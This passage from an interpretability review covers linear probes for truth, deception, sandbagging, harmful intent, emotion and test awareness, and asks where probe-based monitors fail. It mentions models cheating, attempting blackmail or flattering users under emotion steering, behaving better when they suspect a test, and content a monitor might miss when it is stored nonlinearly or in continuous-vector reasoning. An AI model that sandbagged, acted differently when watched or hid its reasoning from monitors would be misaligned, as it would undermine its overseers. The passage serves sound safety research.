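The resulting account is more detailed and consists entirely of directions, some general and some specific to one kind of truth. The model may not use the general ones. Steering along specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. Chat training also changed how the directions were arranged. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.62 after chat training.

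Deception probes have a similar problem. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three datasets, two from an insider-trading scenario and one on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. These probes scored between 0.61 and 0.87. Probes trained on the same kind of data as each test set scored between 0.87 and 0.95, even when limited to 100 directions taken from the role-play data.

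Yoo and Skapars then kept the role-play training but restricted the probe to a few of those 100 directions. In one version, a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction, described the contrast, and judged whether it would carry over to other situations. In another, they picked the best directions using labels from the test set, to estimate roughly how well the probe could do with a better choice of directions. The table gives scores for the two harder tests.

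| Directions the probe could use | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Chosen with test labels | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Descriptions in words helped find directions that transfer, though only a little for sandbagging. The study covered one model and one source of training data, and did not test whether the model uses the directions.

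The results in *Rift* (2026) are more encouraging. A probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a perfect score. A detector built on the model Qwen also worked on two other model families. Activations from different models have different lengths, so the method describes each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 shared reference examples. The detector therefore reads relations between activations. The perfect score shows that the signal survives translation, but not that it would survive a different motive for lying, which is where the truth probes failed.

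The interpretability researcher Sam Marks gives a reason to expect such failures. A model might give people the answer it believes is right, or the answer they believe is right. These are usually the same, so it may be hard to collect examples where they differ. Without those examples, a probe can learn either one. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where researchers know what worries them but lack the data to isolate it.

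### Harmful intent and the case against dictionaries

Smith and colleagues ran the best-known comparison between plain probes and dictionaries. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on requests from other sources with other jailbreaks. A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. No single dictionary atom could fit even the training data. Groups of about 20 atoms could fit it, but they did clearly worse on the new data. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

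The team had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful atoms would ignore accidental patterns that a probe with thousands of weights might pick up. One problem was that the dictionary had lost information. When they trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score on new data fell by 0.048. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though they still found atoms useful for spotting flaws in data, such as the missing question marks.

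Marks replied that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalize better, so the experiment provides little evidence about dictionaries in particular. Another commenter in the discussion imagined that the model represents "schmarmful intent", a concept that has a 0.98 correlation with what the researchers call harmful intent. An atom for schmarmful intent would correctly describe the model, but a probe trained on the researchers' labels would still detect harmful intent better. Goodfire objects that such comparisons may underestimate dictionaries because they use clean labels and test data close to the training data. However, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data.

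None of these explanations requires harmful intent to be represented on a curve, and the linear probe's success suggests that a curved model would have added little.

Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can make a brief signal too small to detect. If 10 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.001, but the maximum is 1. The paper's new probes pass each activation through a small neural network and then rely on the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text.

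These designs coped better with long prompts, but broad generalization also required varied training data. The best probes matched a classifier based on a full language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The error rate fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was unsure. Jailbreaks and long conversations remain difficult. The improvement on long prompts came from changing how the probes combined information across tokens, which suggests that how a monitor does this can matter more than the shape it detects at any one token.

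### Emotion

Emotion has the best-described geometry of these properties, partly because psychologists had already mapped emotions, often by *valence* (unpleasant to pleasant) and *arousal* (calm to excited).

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the overall average to get a vector for that emotion. The direction in which these vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The vectors also responded to amounts. For example, the vector for "terrified" was more active in later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg.

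These vectors matter for safety because, in tests, steering with them changed how often the model cheated on tasks, attempted blackmail or flattered the user. The map-like layout is weaker evidence, since Sofroniew and colleagues expect that simple word embeddings might show it too. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a similar layout in a Gemma model without chat training. More than half of the emotions fell on the negative side in that model, but human ratings of the same words predicted an even stronger skew, so the skew came from the word list.

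Researchers disagree about the exact shape of emotion representations. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes a circle. Linear regression recovered valence with a correlation of 0.97 and arousal with 0.87, although the target ratings came from the model itself. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, describe a V, with neutral emotions at the point and intense ones, pleasant or unpleasant, at the ends of the arms.

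Choi and Weber measured what a curved model adds by comparing a flat map of the emotions with one based on distances along the data, as in the earlier test on years. With only one dimension, the curved map kept neighbouring emotions together much better because it could straighten the V into a line. The difference almost vanished with two or more dimensions. They conclude that the space is modestly curved but linear methods approximate it well.

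An activation's position between emotions also carried information. When a model misclassified a text's emotion, the activation tended to lie closer to the boundary between the right answer and the wrong one. Using distances from linear boundaries alone, Choi and Weber could predict with 78% accuracy whether Gemma 2 9B had classified a text correctly, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common outcome.

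Sofroniew and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect a lasting emotional state, one that stays active while a character talks about something else. In the training dialogues, characters expressed, hid or didn't mention an emotion. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time on held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

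Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model probably represents it nonlinearly or in its *keys* and *values*, the vectors that attention computes at each position so that later positions can look them up. There is some support for a lookup, because when a text mentioned a person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in later layers. If the model works this way, a monitor could read the emotion with an ordinary direction, but only when the model retrieves it. There may also be no lasting state.

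### Awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for this suspicion by subtracting a model's average activations on real-use texts from its average activations on test texts. It did this for six datasets at each of 80 layers, which produced 480 probes, and used a separate labelled dataset to pick the best probe from each of the six. As a check, it compared the probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same approach to models of different sizes.

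*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that, at some layers of each, a linear boundary separated evaluation contexts from non-evaluation contexts. The models' outputs expressed only part of this distinction, so a probe could reveal awareness that the text omits. Post-training sharpened the separation, and linear steering could partly control it.

It is harder to establish what these probes detect. As with the descriptions of Claude's unspoken suspicions, they may only detect how artificial a prompt looks. The 2026 study cites a paper whose title asks whether evaluation awareness is just sensitivity to format. New data that would be difficult for the probes would be a test that looks like ordinary use, or an ordinary request laid out like an exam. A curve might help if suspicion comes in degrees, as in the hypothetical example of the twenty atoms,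 but probes that contrast two averages can't show whether a curve exists.

### Storage that no direction can read

None of the studies described here shows linear readers missing safety-relevant content because of its format. Linear probes detected truth, deception and harmful intent once they had the right training examples. The lasting emotional state is the closest candidate for content that linear readers would miss, but nobody has shown that it exists.

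Networks can, however, store content in a way that defeats linear readers. Suppose a network has to remember two signs, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each either 1 or −1, in a single number:

x = s₁ + 0.1·s₂

The four possible values of *x* are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The sign of *x* gives *s*₁. But *s*₂ is −1, 1, −1 and 1 for these values in order, so no single cut-off can recover it. To read *s*₂, one has to find *s*₁, subtract it from *x*, and look at what remains.

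In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues found a trained version of this in the recurrent networks mentioned earlier, which had to memorize and repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks stored tokens at different scales, like the layers of an onion, and any direction cuts through several layers. Networks with 48 or 64 units found only this solution. Networks with 128 or more units learned to keep each position's token in its own linear subspace, although the layered method could still work alongside it.

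That proves such storage is possible, and suggests that networks use it when their activations have too little room. Large transformers need it less, because their activations have thousands of entries and attention lets them retrieve information from earlier tokens instead of packing everything into one activation. But they also have far more to represent, and the capacity results of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng imply that a network can fit more features into an activation if it doesn't need to read them linearly.

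The closest known case of nonlinear storage in a transformer was the Othello board, which looked nonlinear until researchers changed the labels. This is a reason not to assume that a linear probe failed because the information is stored nonlinearly. It is weaker evidence about whether nonlinear storage exists elsewhere. As the 2024 paper points out, causal studies of neural networks typically change only linear representations, so they would be a poor way to find onion representations.

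### What has to be readable before a word appears

There is a general reason to expect linear readers to work eventually. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation *x* by a fixed vector for that token. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is

(u_yes − u_no)·x

which is a linear reading. Take the gym whose open days no line can separate from its closed ones in the plane of the weekday circle. If a model answers "Is the gym open today?" correctly, some layer must have turned the day into a difference along the line between "yes" and "no". In the same way, content in any format has to affect a linear reading before it can affect a choice of words.

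This guarantees that the choice becomes readable, but not the reason for it. A model that answers "yes" because it is true and one that answers "yes" to please the user can have the same final scores. Content that matters later may not affect the current scores. In the three-state process described earlier, two observers with different beliefs can give the next symbol the same odds and differ only about the one after it.

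The guarantee may therefore come too late. If a harmful plan first affects the scores at the word that reveals it, a monitor at the output detects the plan no sooner than someone reading the text. In practice, linear readers have often worked earlier. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant", before the model had written anything, and found a correlation of 0.87 with the same measurements during the response. The refusal directions also come from activations before the answer starts. But in both cases researchers knew what to look for, and what they measured concerned the answer about to begin rather than a plan for much later.

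The guarantee covers even less of the process in models that reason in continuous vectors. An ordinary model that reasons step by step generates a token and takes it as its next input. Some experimental models instead feed an activation back in directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas an activation is a list of thousands of numbers. People can't read these intermediate steps as text, and only the final answer has to pass through the linear reading that turns activations into scores for words.

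This doesn't make the intermediate steps nonlinear. The next pass through the model also begins by taking weighted sums, and researchers can fit probes to these vectors as they do to any others. But these vectors carry reasoning from one step to the next, much as a recurrent network's state carries a running list, and training might pack them just as tightly. That would depend largely on whether the model can still use attention to look back at its earlier vectors, which the small networks that learned to store tokens in layers could not do.
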